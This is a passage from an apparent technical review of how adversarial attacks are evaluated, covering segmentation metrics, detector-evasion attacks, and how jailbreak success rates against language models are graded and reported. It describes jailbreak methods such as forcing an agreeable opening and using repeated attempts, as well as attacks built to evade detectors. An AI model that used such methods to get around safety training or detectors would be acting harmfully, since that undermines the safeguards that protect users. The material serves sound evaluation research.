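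Yu and colleagues could have separated the two causes further by running AutoAttack on K merged scores, each the higher of a real class's score and its dummy's. All of AutoAttack's losses would then have been aimed at the right goal. That test would show how much of the improvement depends on DAWA's weighting and how much comes from applying the conversion rule before the attack begins.

The new attack also changes the ranking on CIFAR-10. The PGD-AT version leads the MART version by 8.4 points under AutoAttack but trails it by 10.3 under DAWA with targets. The 29.52% is also below the more than 40% that Tramèr and colleagues report for ordinary adversarial training on ResNet-18, the same type of network, at this budget. Training details may account for some of that gap. Still, DUCAT seems to reach its high clean accuracy by making the usual trade-off with robustness rather than avoiding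 it.

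## Segmentation models and attack detectors

A classifier gives each image one label, so an attack on that image either causes an error or doesn't. A semantic segmentation model labels every pixel, for example as "road", "car" or "bird", and an attack may change only some of these labels. Researchers score such partial failures in several ways, and the same altered images can look almost harmless on one score and severe on another.

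### Three scores for one set of labels

Pixel accuracy is the share of all pixels that have the correct label. Intersection over union (IoU) considers one class at a time:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN).

Here TP is the number of pixels that the model correctly assigns to the class, FP is the number that it wrongly assigns to the class, and FN is the number that belong to the class but receive another label. Mean IoU (mIoU) is the average IoU over all classes.

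*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, European Conference on Computer Vision, 2024) compares two ways to compute mIoU over a test set. Dataset-wide mIoU adds up the pixel counts for each class over all images, then computes one IoU per class. Per-image mIoU computes the IoUs on each image separately, then averages them.

For example, suppose there are ten images of 10,000 pixels each, with only the classes "bird" and "background". Nine images each contain a 100-pixel bird, and the tenth contains a 5,100-pixel bird. The model labels every pixel correctly until an attack makes it label all nine small birds as background.

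| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 99,100 of 100,000 pixels | 99.1% |
| Dataset-wide mIoU | Average of 85.0% for "bird" and 99.1% for "background" | 92.0% |
| Per-image mIoU | Nine images at 49.5% and one at 100% | about 55% |

The attack erased nine of the ten birds, but pixel accuracy fell by less than one point. The dataset-wide score stays high because the remaining large bird contains 85% of all bird pixels. The per-image score gives each small bird the same weight as the large one.

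### Why cross-entropy keeps attacking wrong pixels

The simplest way to attack a segmentation model is to run PGD on the cross-entropy averaged over all pixels. This creates a loss mismatch that doesn't arise with a single-label classifier. Once a classifier has mislabelled an image, raising the loss further does the attack no harm. In segmentation, all pixels share one perturbation, and each input pixel affects the labels of many pixels around it. Any part of the perturbation used to raise the loss on pixels that are already wrong is therefore unavailable for changing the others.

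Suppose one pixel is already misclassified, with a probability of 0.4 for its correct class. Lowering that probability to 0.001 raises the pixel's cross-entropy by 6.0 but changes no score. Another pixel is still classified correctly, with a probability of 0.55 for its correct class and 0.45 for one other. Swapping these two probabilities causes a new error but raises the loss by only 0.2. The first change therefore raises the attack's loss as much as about 30 new errors of the second kind.

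The Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA), which Croce and others developed, contains four attacks with different losses, which Halmosi and colleagues describe:

- Masked cross-entropy ignores any pixel that is already wrong.
- Balanced cross-entropy, which comes from an earlier attack called SegPGD, reweights the pixels instead of dropping some of them.
- Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. It cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, for any pixel.
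- A masked spherical loss rescales the scores at each pixel to unit length and lowers the correct one.

In the example above, Jensen–Shannon divergence reduces the advantage of the useless change from about 30 new errors to between seven and eight. Masking removes the advantage completely, but a newly misclassified pixel may become correct again at the next step, because the loss excludes pixels that are already misclassified. An older attack, dense adversary generation (DAG), also excludes them.

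These changes bring the loss closer to pixel accuracy but not to per-image mIoU, because the loss gives a pixel in a small bird no more weight than a pixel of sky. An attack on per-image mIoU would need to give extra weight to small objects.

### The ECCV 2024 re-evaluation

Adversarial training usually lowers a classifier's clean accuracy somewhat, but several published segmentation models appeared to be robust while performing almost as well as normal models on clean images. Halmosi and colleagues suspected that the attacks used to test these models had been too weak.

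They assembled ten attacks and gave each an L∞ budget of 8/255. Four came from SEA and ran for 300 steps each. Two were their own and used 200 steps of Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel. PAdam-CE maximises ordinary cross-entropy, and PAdam-Cos lowers the cosine similarity between the scores and the correct labels. The other four, ALMAProx, PDPGD, and DAG with two step sizes, search for a small perturbation that causes enough errors. The team scaled these perturbations to fit the budget.

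The 22 robust models covered the main adversarial training methods on two datasets, PASCAL VOC (everyday objects) and Cityscapes (street scenes). The team ran every attack on every image and kept the most damaging result.

Every model trained on half clean and half adversarial images collapsed, with none of the three scores above 0.51% on either dataset in the team's main results. These models included published checkpoints from two methods, DDC-AT and PGD-AT. The original SegPGD-AT checkpoints were unavailable, so the team trained its own with the original code, which makes the evidence about the published SegPGD results less direct. The team also processed the images differently from the original papers, but it reproduced the published values when it followed their procedures.

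Models trained only on adversarial images kept some robustness. The table gives scores on PASCAL VOC before and after the combined attack. "Foreground" is pixel accuracy excluding background pixels. The first two models use PSPNet, and the last two are from the SEA paper.

| Model | Pixel accuracy | Foreground | Dataset-wide mIoU | Per-image mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDC-AT, half adversarial | 91.4% → 0.0% | 87.0% → 0.0% | 67.5% → 0.0% | 69.3% → 0.0% |
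| SegPGD-AT, all adversarial | 79.1% → 46.2% | 38.5% → 9.1% | 23.3% → 5.9% | 36.1% → 13.3% |
| SEA paper, tiny | 92.8% → 71.8% | 86.4% → 53.0% | 72.1% → 32.8% | 74.1% → 13.2% |
| SEA paper, small | 93.1% → 70.6% | 88.5% → 55.5% | 73.5% → 32.7% | 75.1% → 12.9% |

Under attack, the two SEA models had the highest pixel accuracy of the robust models, at 71.8% and 70.6%. They beat the SegPGD-AT model by about 25 points on pixel accuracy and 27 on dataset-wide mIoU, but were no better than it on per-image mIoU. Reporting only per-image mIoU would therefore hide their lead on the other two metrics.

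The high pixel accuracy is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because background makes up 74% of the pixels in the PASCAL VOC validation set. A model that labelled every pixel "background" would score about 74% under any attack. The foreground figures are better evidence that the SEA models resist attack, since these models still labelled more than half of the foreground pixels correctly, compared with only 9% for the SegPGD-AT model.

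### Small objects and stray pixels

Halmosi and colleagues attribute the gap between the two kinds of mIoU to a size bias in the SEA models, which are robust on large objects at the expense of small ones. As evidence, they note that the SEA and SegPGD-AT models have very similar distributions of single-image scores despite the large difference in dataset-wide mIoU. In two example images with birds, the attack removes the small birds from the segmentation completely but leaves the large one mostly intact.

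Stray pixels could also lower the per-image score, because if a model assigns even one pixel to a class that isn't in the image, that class has an IoU of zero. Suppose the labels for a bird and its background are perfect except for three stray pixels, each in a different absent class. If the per-image average includes every class that appears in either the correct labels or the prediction, mIoU drops from 100% to about 40%. The dataset-wide score would hardly change. Comparing IoU for objects of different sizes would separate this effect from size bias.

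The team's method of choosing the strongest attack may also slightly favour one score. For mIoU, the team kept the attack that did the most damage to each image, which gives the worst case for the per-image average but not always for the dataset-wide score. In the bird example, erasing one small bird leaves that image with an mIoU of 49.5%, while labelling 900 background pixels "bird" leaves it with 50.5%. An image-by-image choice would keep the first attack. But on the whole test set, the first attack lowers dataset-wide mIoU by 0.9 points and the second by 7.0. The true worst-case dataset-wide scores could therefore be lower than the reported ones, even with the same attacks.

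The per-image scores are also only upper bounds, and perhaps loose ones, because none of the ten attacks gives extra weight to small objects.

### No single attack was strongest

The table gives per-image mIoU on Cityscapes for three DeepLabv3 models under individual attacks. The results show how much a better-matched loss helps in practice.

| Attack | DDC-AT, half adversarial | PGD-AT, all adversarial | SegPGD-AT, all adversarial |
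|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.63% | 33.37% | 32.68% |
| PAdam-CE (ordinary cross-entropy) | 1.09% | 20.66% | 23.11% |
| SEA, Jensen–Shannon | 0.74% | 17.15% | 25.14% |
| SEA, masked cross-entropy | 1.03% | 18.13% | 26.23% |
| SEA, balanced cross-entropy | 2.81% | 17.74% | 25.48% |
| ALMAProx | 1.35% | 30.86% | 30.53% |
| DAG, smaller steps | 45.29% | 33.51% | 32.80% |
| All ten combined | 0.02% | 15.86% | 21.82% |

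On the PGD-AT model, the three SEA losses did better than ordinary cross-entropy, as the argument about wasted effort predicts. On the SegPGD-AT model, ordinary cross-entropy was the strongest single attack, at least two points ahead of every other. The SEA attacks use a different optimiser and more steps, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the loss. They do show that a loss closer to the metric doesn't always produce a stronger attack.

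DAG is the clearest counterexample. It ignores pixels that are already wrong, which suits the metric, but it left the last two models with slightly higher scores than on clean images. ALMAProx has a different problem because it looks for the smallest perturbation that makes 99% of pixels wrong. On a model with some robustness, that perturbation may be much larger than the budget. Scaling it down to fit the budget can then remove most of the damage, even though a search within the budget for fewer errors would have succeeded.

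### Segmentation attacks since 2024

In later comparisons, which attack looks stronger also depends on the score. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) collects published results for an adversarially trained PSPNet under ten-step attacks at 8/255. SegPGD left 20.59% mIoU, and the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD, left 20.67%. On mean class accuracy, which averages the share of correct pixels in each class, SegPGD left 43.13% and the basic method left 40.05%. SegPGD was therefore slightly stronger than the basic method on mIoU but clearly weaker on mean class accuracy. CosPGD, which combines cosine similarity with cross-entropy, was the strongest on both, leaving 17.05% mIoU and 38.75% mean class accuracy.

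New attacks are still mostly compared by mIoU. *FSPGD* (2025) creates perturbations on one model and tests them on another, to attack models whose internals the attacker can't see. It reports a lower average mIoU than an earlier attack, RP-PGD, with the same budget, step size and number of steps. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) compares its attack, EroSeg, with PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD and RP-PGD at 3 to 50 steps, and reports consistently lower mIoU for EroSeg. These rankings are useful for choosing an attack, but a lower dataset-wide mIoU doesn't show that an attack is also better at removing small objects.

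### Attacking a classifier and a detector together

Detectors raise a similar problem because an attack must both cause an error and escape detection, as with the defence by Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann. A detector typically gives each image a suspicion score and rejects images that score above a threshold.

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, define success accordingly. Among images that the classifier originally labelled correctly, they count the share that end up both misclassified and undetected, then report

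system robust accuracy = 1 − joint success rate.

If an attack causes errors on 90% of images and a third of those errors pass the detector, the joint success rate is 30% and system robust accuracy is 70%. System robust accuracy also depends on the detector's threshold. A detector that rejected every image would score 100%, so a paper also needs to report the false positive rate, which is the share of clean images that the detector rejects.

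Their detector assumes that an adversarial change grows sharply at a few layers of the network. It combines two scores. Recovery testing (RT) uses small networks, trained on clean images, to reconstruct the features of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer. Its score is high when the reconstruction errors are large and concentrated in a few layers. Logit-layer testing (LT) slightly changes the image and measures how much the prediction changes relative to the internal features.

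The combined score, RLT, is the sum of the squares of RT and LT after both are put on a common scale based on clean images, where typical values are near zero. Because of the squares, an unusually low value raises the score as much as an unusually high one. An attacker who pushed RT and LT as low as possible could therefore trigger the detector.

Standard attacks do not target the detector, which is a goal mismatch. On CIFAR-10, RLT separated clean images from AutoAttack's images almost perfectly, with an area under the curve (the probability that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one) of 99.99%. Against an attack also optimised to evade the detector, with a budget of 8/255, system robust accuracy was only 33.70% at a false positive rate of 5%.

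### Combining two goals in one loss

Attacks usually add a penalty for the detector score, weighted by λ, to the classification loss. This weighted sum can be higher for a failed attack than for a successful one. Suppose one altered image has a margin of 5, so it is clearly misclassified, but its suspicion score is 1 above the threshold, so the detector flags it. Another has a margin of 0.5 and a suspicion score 0.5 below the threshold. With λ = 1, the first image scores 5 − 1 = 4 and the second scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, although only the second attack succeeds.

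If D is the suspicion score and τ the threshold, an objective that matches the event exactly is

maximise min[margin, τ − D(x + δ)].

This is positive only when both conditions hold. It may still be hard to optimise, because the two goals can conflict. Yun and colleagues measured this conflict on 1,000 images that had already fooled the classifier. On 99.8% of them, the gradient that would increase misclassification opposed the gradient that would lower the RT score, with a median cosine similarity of −0.76, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. For LT the median was 0.09, so there was little conflict.

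The combined score is also hard to optimise directly. Its common scale comes from ranking a value among the scores of a finite set of clean images, so it rises in steps and, like the classification error, has no useful gradient. Yun and colleagues kept the exact values when computing the score but replaced the steps with a straight line when computing gradients. The attack therefore had to use a loss that did not exactly match the metric.

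### Attacking one score and measuring another

Yun and colleagues then aimed the same weighted-sum attack at RT, LT or RLT and measured the result with each detector score. The table gives system robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a threshold that rejects half of clean images. The original table doesn't label its axes, but only this arrangement fits the averages in the text.

| Score the detector uses | Attack on RLT | Attack on RT | Attack on LT |
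|---|---|---|---|
| RLT | 68.53% | 72.06% | 73.05% |
| RT | 78.75% | 75.56% | 81.58% |
| LT | 47.28% | 64.49% | 46.48% |

Attacking the deployed score directly gave the lowest average in every row. Attacking a different score overstated robustness by widely varying amounts. If the detector used LT, an attack on RT would overstate robustness by 18 points, while an attack on RLT would overstate it by less than one. The attacks on LT and RLT are effectively tied, since their reported spreads are about four points each.

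This experiment supports matching the objective to the metric, but a second attack shows that matching isn't enough. Orthogonal-PGD is also designed to fool the classifier and evade the detector, but it adjusts its steps so that progress on one goal interferes less with the other, rather than adding the two losses. Yun and colleagues ran it against each score, again with a threshold that rejects half of clean images. In the comparison below, both attacks target the score that the detector uses.

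| Score attacked and used | Weighted sum | Orthogonal-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| RT | 75.56% | 56.17% |
| LT | 46.48% | 55.30% |
| RLT | 68.53% | 80.77% |

Orthogonal-PGD was 19 points stronger than the weighted sum against RT, but the weighted sum was 9 points stronger against LT and 12 points stronger against RLT. The conflict between gradients may explain the RT result, since Orthogonal-PGD is designed for goals that interfere with each other. These differences are larger than most of those caused by attacking the wrong score.

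The two attacks also lead to different conclusions about whether combining the scores helps. RT alone looks more robust than RLT under the weighted sum, but RLT is almost 25 points ahead under Orthogonal-PGD. The lower of the two results for each detector is 56.17% for RT, 46.48% for LT and 68.53% for RLT, so the combination still scores highest. Counting an image as a failure if either attack succeeded on it could lower all three figures further.

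At the stricter threshold, which rejects only 5% of clean images, the weighted-sum attack reduced RLT's system robust accuracy to between 20.72% and 23.39%, depending on λ, compared with 33.70% under Orthogonal-PGD. Yun and colleagues used Orthogonal-PGD to compare RLT with BEYOND, a detector that relies on a large additional network, and BEYOND scored 13.80%. RLT's accuracy under the weighted-sum attack is still higher than that, but BEYOND might also lose accuracy under the same attack. At a smaller budget of 0.01, BEYOND scored 88.38% and RLT 75.40%.

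## Attack success rates for language models

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around this training, and red teaming is testing a model with such attacks. Papers usually summarise the results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a grader counts as successful. The grader may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, or a second language model with written instructions.

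An attacker can't directly optimise for harmful help, because someone has to read the whole response to judge it. Some automated attacks therefore raise the probability that the response begins with a fixed, agreeable opening. Two of the eight attacks that Nikolić, Sun and colleagues tested in *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) work this way. These attacks use the opening as a surrogate for harmful help, assuming that a model that starts by agreeing will usually go on to help. If it doesn't, the attack has a loss mismatch.

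The grader can introduce a second error, because its verdict is only an estimate of whether the model gave harmful help. With an image classifier, anyone can check whether the label matches the correct one.

### One hundred responses and three success rates

Suppose an attack produces one response to each of 100 harmful requests, with these invented results:

| What the response does | With the fixed opening | Without it |
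|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 30 | 12 |
| Doesn't refuse, but gives no useful harmful help | 38 | 8 |
| Gives useful harmful help | 7 | 5 |

The success rate is 75% if a paper counts agreeable openings as successes, 58% if it counts responses that don't refuse, and 12% if it counts useful harmful answers. The first two figures overstate the help the attacker received by factors of about six and five, respectively.

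The opposite error can also occur. Five of the useful answers don't begin with the fixed opening, so the attack would treat them as poor results. It might then replace the prompts that produced them with prompts that produce the opening but no useful answer. An attack that searched for useful answers might have obtained them for 40 of the 100 requests.

If the grading is correct, the 12% is a lower bound on what an attacker with the same access and a better objective could achieve, just as accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. The 75% is neither a lower nor an upper bound, because the model may agree without helping or help without using those words.

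### Grading for usefulness

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) argues that many published success rates are exaggerated. One earlier paper reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for an attack that translated requests into another language. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 requests in six categories that the major model providers prohibit. Each request has an answer that a person could check. A language model then grades each response on whether it refuses (1 or 0), how specific it is, and how convincing it is. The last two ratings run from 1 to 5, and the grader rescales them to run from 0 to 1:

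score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A refusal always scores zero. A non-refusal rated 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness scores (0.25 + 0.75)/2, or 0.5. The formula's weakness is that a completely vague answer with the top rating for convincingness also scores 0.5, and a convincing answer may be wrong.

To test the grader, five people rated 1,361 responses from four models to 60 of the requests, under 17 jailbreaks. Souly and colleagues took the median rating for each response, also rescaled it from 0 to 1, and compared it with the scores from several automated graders. In the table, a positive bias means the grader overstated success. The rank correlation compares how people and the grader ranked the jailbreaks used on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

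| Grader | Average bias | Average absolute error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| Language model asked whether the response refuses | +0.354 | 0.407 | −0.291 |
| GPT-4 rating of harmfulness | +0.208 | 0.262 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.161 | 0.197 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, small trained model | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.900 |
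| StrongREJECT, written rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |

The search for refusal phrases overstated success by almost half the scale and tended to rank less effective jailbreaks above more effective ones. OpenAI's moderation tool understated success on average. The size of these biases depends partly on the sample, because a lenient grader can overstate success by more when more of the responses are harmless.

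The HarmBench classifier, which other researchers released at about the same time, checks whether a response is an instance of the requested behaviour. It did nearly as well as StrongREJECT. The results are therefore good evidence for grading responses by what they provide, but weaker evidence for StrongREJECT's particular rubric.

Souly and colleagues used the rubric to score 37 jailbreaks against three models. Most scored far below the success rates reported in the papers that introduced them. Attacks that searched for a useful answer were among the most effective, although they also differed from the others in ways besides their objective.

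### Answers that lose quality under attack

A jailbreak can make a model's answers worse, which is one reason for the gap between non-refusal and useful help. Souly and colleagues tested this by using the same jailbreaks on a model without safety training, which would have answered anyway, and on harmless exam questions given to GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals elsewhere tended to reduce answer quality most. This may explain why counting non-refusals ranked the attacks backwards.

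Nikolić and colleagues measured the loss on questions with known answers. They made models refuse ordinary mathematics or biology questions, attacked those models, and checked whether the resulting answers were correct. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the attack) / original accuracy.

The accuracy after the attack covers only the questions that the model answered, so refusals do not affect it. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. The most damaging attack had a tax of 91% on that set, which leaves an accuracy of about 8%, while some others caused almost no loss. Under two of the attacks, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered more than 99% of a set of reworded mathematics questions, but its accuracy on them fell by up to 26%. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear correlation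 between an attack's success rate and its tax.

They also found that larger models did not have a lower tax, but results from newer models differ. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its original accuracy, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% with maximum reasoning.

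The two studies are not directly comparable. Most of the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues used came from experienced testers rather than academic papers. For each jailbreak, they reported the best accuracy from ten ways of asking the questions. They also measured accuracy over all the questions, so a missing answer counted as an error.

The small average loss for Opus 4.6 may not apply to harder work. Across all the models, the relative loss was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a task with several steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on average. Choosing the right option is also easier than writing a complete plan that works. It is therefore unsafe to adjust non-refusal rates by a fixed discount for lost quality, because the loss depends on the model, the attack and the task.

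### Different graders on the same responses

Many red-teaming papers do not define what they count as harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition and only five had developed their own. Most of the rest relied on an earlier source or left the grader to decide what was harmful.

Wan and colleagues then ran eight graders on the same 1,040 responses from one attack on two Llama models. One of the researchers had labelled 48 of these responses, or 4.6%, as successful attacks. The table compares four of the graders with those labels. The rates in the last column are calculated from the counts.

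| Grader | Successes missed | Extra responses counted | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

The moderation tool's overall rate is only one point too high, but just 13 of the 58 responses it flagged were labelled successes. Its missed successes and false alarms largely cancelled out, so a success rate close to the human one is not enough to show that a grader works.

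The attack success rate also depends on the cutoff for success. One grader rated responses from 1 to 5, and the rate was 4.6% when ratings of 3 or more counted as successes but 1.3% when only ratings of 5 did.

Some of these differences reflect different definitions of harm rather than mistakes. The moderation tool has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were responses to requests for misinformation. But it also flagged refusals that mentioned bombs, which is an error. The human labels come from one person applying one definition of harm, so they are a useful reference but not definitive.

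*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six graders on two sets of human-labelled responses. JADES, which divides each request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, was the most accurate, with 92.3% on the first set and 95.2% on the second. StrongREJECT was second on both, with 89.5% and 93.0%. Each set came from a paper that had also proposed one of the six graders, so a grader might have an advantage on its own set. JADES's lead is more convincing because it also came first on the set that accompanied a rival grader.

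When few attacks succeed, a grader can have high overall accuracy even if many of the successes it counts are false. The second set had 73 successful attacks among 330 responses. The grader from JailbreakBench, another benchmark, classified 85.5% of the responses correctly, but only 64.7% of those it counted as successes were real. The published figures imply about 55 correct detections, 30 false alarms and 18 misses. Because the misses partly offset the false alarms, the grader's measured success rate would be about 26%, close to the true 22%.

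*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four graders with human labels on responses from four models under five attacks. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the graders were on average only slightly better than chance.

That result is less general than it seems, because people labelled only responses that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful. This removed most of the obvious refusals, which are the easiest responses to grade. Suppose a grader is right on all of 900 obvious refusals but on only half of 100 doubtful responses. Its overall accuracy is 95%, although it is no better than chance on the responses that determine the success rate. Similarly, all eight of Wan and colleagues' graders agreed on 928 responses, but 39 of the 48 labelled successes were among the other 112.

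*A Coin Flip for Safety* also leaves the size of the false-alarm problem unclear. Its counts imply that people considered about 22% of the flagged responses harmful, but it reports 78%.

The same paper followed several attacks as they progressed and found no clear rise in how harmful people considered the responses. This suggests that an attack can improve on its own objective without obtaining more harmful answers. But the labels cover only flagged responses, so they can't show whether the attacks produced more flagged responses over time.

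### One attempt or the best of many

Success rates also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets for each request. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p at 1%, one attempt succeeds 1% of the time, but at least one of 392 succeeds 98% of the time.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses this calculation to criticise a published comparison between a new attack, with a reported success rate of 89%, and an established one, with 31%. The new attack generated 392 responses to each request and selected the most promising for grading, while the established attack generated only one final response. The gap therefore doesn't show that the new attack was better on a single attempt.

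As a simple baseline, Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model and sampled 50 responses to each. The grader counted at least one response as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had compared 17 jailbreaks on this model, with about 50 attempts each, and reported success rates of 88% for the best and less than 60% for most. The two studies used different graders, so the five-point gap means little, but the baseline shows that repetition alone can account for much of a high success rate.

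Two models with the same attack success rate for one attempt can have very different rates when the attacker gets many attempts. Suppose an attack always succeeds against model G on 20 of 100 requests and never on the others, while each attempt against model H has a 20% chance of succeeding on every request. The average success rate for one attempt is 20% on both models, but with 50 attempts per request it is still 20% on G and almost 100% on H. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they made a model's responses more random. The one-attempt rate stayed at about 20% over most of the range, while the best-of-49 rate rose.

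Repeated attempts also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, an attack that never works has a measured success rate of 0.1% with one attempt per request and about 63% with 1,000. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

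The correction multiplies the measured rate by the grader's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful. If the grader flags a response to 80% of requests and its precision is 25%, the corrected rate is 20%. This rate can be too low when the grader flags several responses to the same request. If it flags four and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one is harmful is 68% rather than 25%. The correction also ignores harmful responses that the grader missed.

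Counting the best of many attempts is reasonable when a real attacker could keep trying. In the tests by Souly and colleagues, no jailbreak averaged above 0.74 on any of the three models. Taking the best result for each request across all the jailbreaks raised the averages to between 0.95 and 0.99. Robust accuracy for an image classifier can be calculated in the same way, by taking the worst case for each image across separate attacks. Best-of-many scoring describes a persistent attacker better than the average over jailbreaks does, but it also selects any scores that the grader set too high.

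### When two success rates are comparable

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison of two attack success rates is meaningful when the rates estimate comparable quantities and the measurements are valid. Comparing the best of 392 attempts with a single attempt fails the first condition.

A grader that makes different errors on different models can break the second. Let α be the true success rate. For one attempt per request, the expected measured rate is

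detection rate × α + false-alarm rate × (1 − α).

A comparison of two models' attack success rates can be unfair even when the grader is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that both have a true success rate of 50%, with a grader that is 80% accurate on each. The measured rate is 46% for the first model and 60% for the second, because the grader makes different errors on each. On the first model, it counts 76% of real successes (the detection rate) and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes (the false-alarm rate). On the second, the detection rate is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 30%.

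Wan and colleagues found such a reversal. Their human labels gave similar success rates for one attack on Llama 2 and Llama 3, at 4.2% and 5.0%. HarmBench gave 4.4% and 1.9%, which makes Llama 3 look safer, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%, which makes it look less safe. Only the moderation tool's difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Larger differences were more stable across graders. All eight gave another attack a success rate 58 to 91 percentage points higher than this one.

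The requests can also make a measurement invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities that were supposedly prohibited, taken from an earlier benchmark. Complying with only one of them would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about safety, even if the grader detects compliance accurately.

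Small tests add random error to these problems. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) distinguishes gaps in the evidence about rare failures that more data can close from those it can't. For example, if an attack succeeds on 1% of attempts, a test with 100 independent attempts has a 37% chance of recording no successes. More attempts would reduce that uncertainty but wouldn't correct a biased grader.

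## Audits of attack evaluations and rules for reporting

The same few errors recur across the re-examined defences. Several groups have tried to catch them systematically by building automatic checks for failed attacks, comparing many attacks under equal conditions, and writing rules for what a paper should report.

### Automatic checks for failed attacks

Pintor and colleagues define six indicators for debugging the evaluation of a defence, each of which detects one way for an attack to fail. Two detect missing or noisy gradients, and one detects a search that stopped while its loss was still improving. The other three, silent success, transfer failure and unconstrained failure, concern the point that the attack returns or the quantity it optimises.

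A silent success occurs when an attack finds a misclassified image during its search but returns a later one that the model classifies correctly. Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the four most widely used Python attack libraries of the time, whose PGD code returned the last point visited instead of the best. They fix it with a wrapper that stores the best point. The wrapper must check for misclassification before comparing losses, because cross-entropy can be higher on a correctly classified image than on a misclassified one.

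This fault can substantially inflate reported accuracy. In a repeat of the original attack on k-Winners-Take-All, accuracy was 67%, but for 23 of the 100 test images the attack had found an adversarial example and failed to return it (silent success). Returning the best point found would have lowered accuracy to about 44% without changing the search.

Transfer failure means an altered image fools the model used in the search but not the model the paper scores. One defence compresses each image with JPEG before classifying it. Compression has no usable gradient, so the original evaluation attacked the network without it. That evaluation also used DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and compression can easily undo such a change. The attack left accuracy at 74% on a version of the defence that also had an output layer designed to mislead gradients. Pintor and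 colleagues then approximated the gradients of both components and searched for confident errors instead of minimal ones, which lowered accuracy to 1%. They changed the gradients and the objective together, so we can't tell from this result how much each change contributed.

Unconstrained failure means that the attack cannot cause an error even with no limit on the size of the change. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the image with one from another class, so the fault must lie in the search or its loss. Deep neural rejection, for example, adds a "reject" class for suspicious images, and attacks on it sometimes got stuck in that class. Taking more steps and steering the attack away from the reject class lowered accuracy from 75% to 3%.

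The table gives accuracy for the seven defences the team re-evaluated. The middle columns show accuracy under Auto-PGD with two losses. For JPEG compression, those two attacks ran on the undefended network.

| Defence | Original attack | Cross-entropy | DLR | Corrected attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
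| Diverse ensemble | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector) | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Neither of the standard losses, cross-entropy and DLR, is reliable against every defence. Cross-entropy fails completely on defensive distillation because its gradient vanishes, while DLR works. Cross-entropy does better than DLR on the two defences that reject suspicious images. In one of them, deep neural rejection, the scores become almost equal for images unlike the training data, so the denominator of DLR becomes extremely small and the loss stops being useful.

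Pintor and colleagues chose most of these defences because earlier work had shown that the defences' evaluations were wrong. The results therefore show that the indicators can find known faults, but not how common those faults are. Two sound evaluations triggered no indicators, although the team stresses that a clean result doesn't rule out a stronger attack. They also could not automate fixing a bad objective, because someone has to design a better loss for each defence.

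A goal mismatch could pass all six checks. Suppose an attack pushes a picture of a cat towards "lorry" and never visits the nearby region labelled "dog". The gradients are usable, the search converges, and no point along the way is misclassified. With no limit on the change, the attack reaches "lorry". Yet accuracy under this attack could greatly overstate robust accuracy.

### Comparing attacks on one scale

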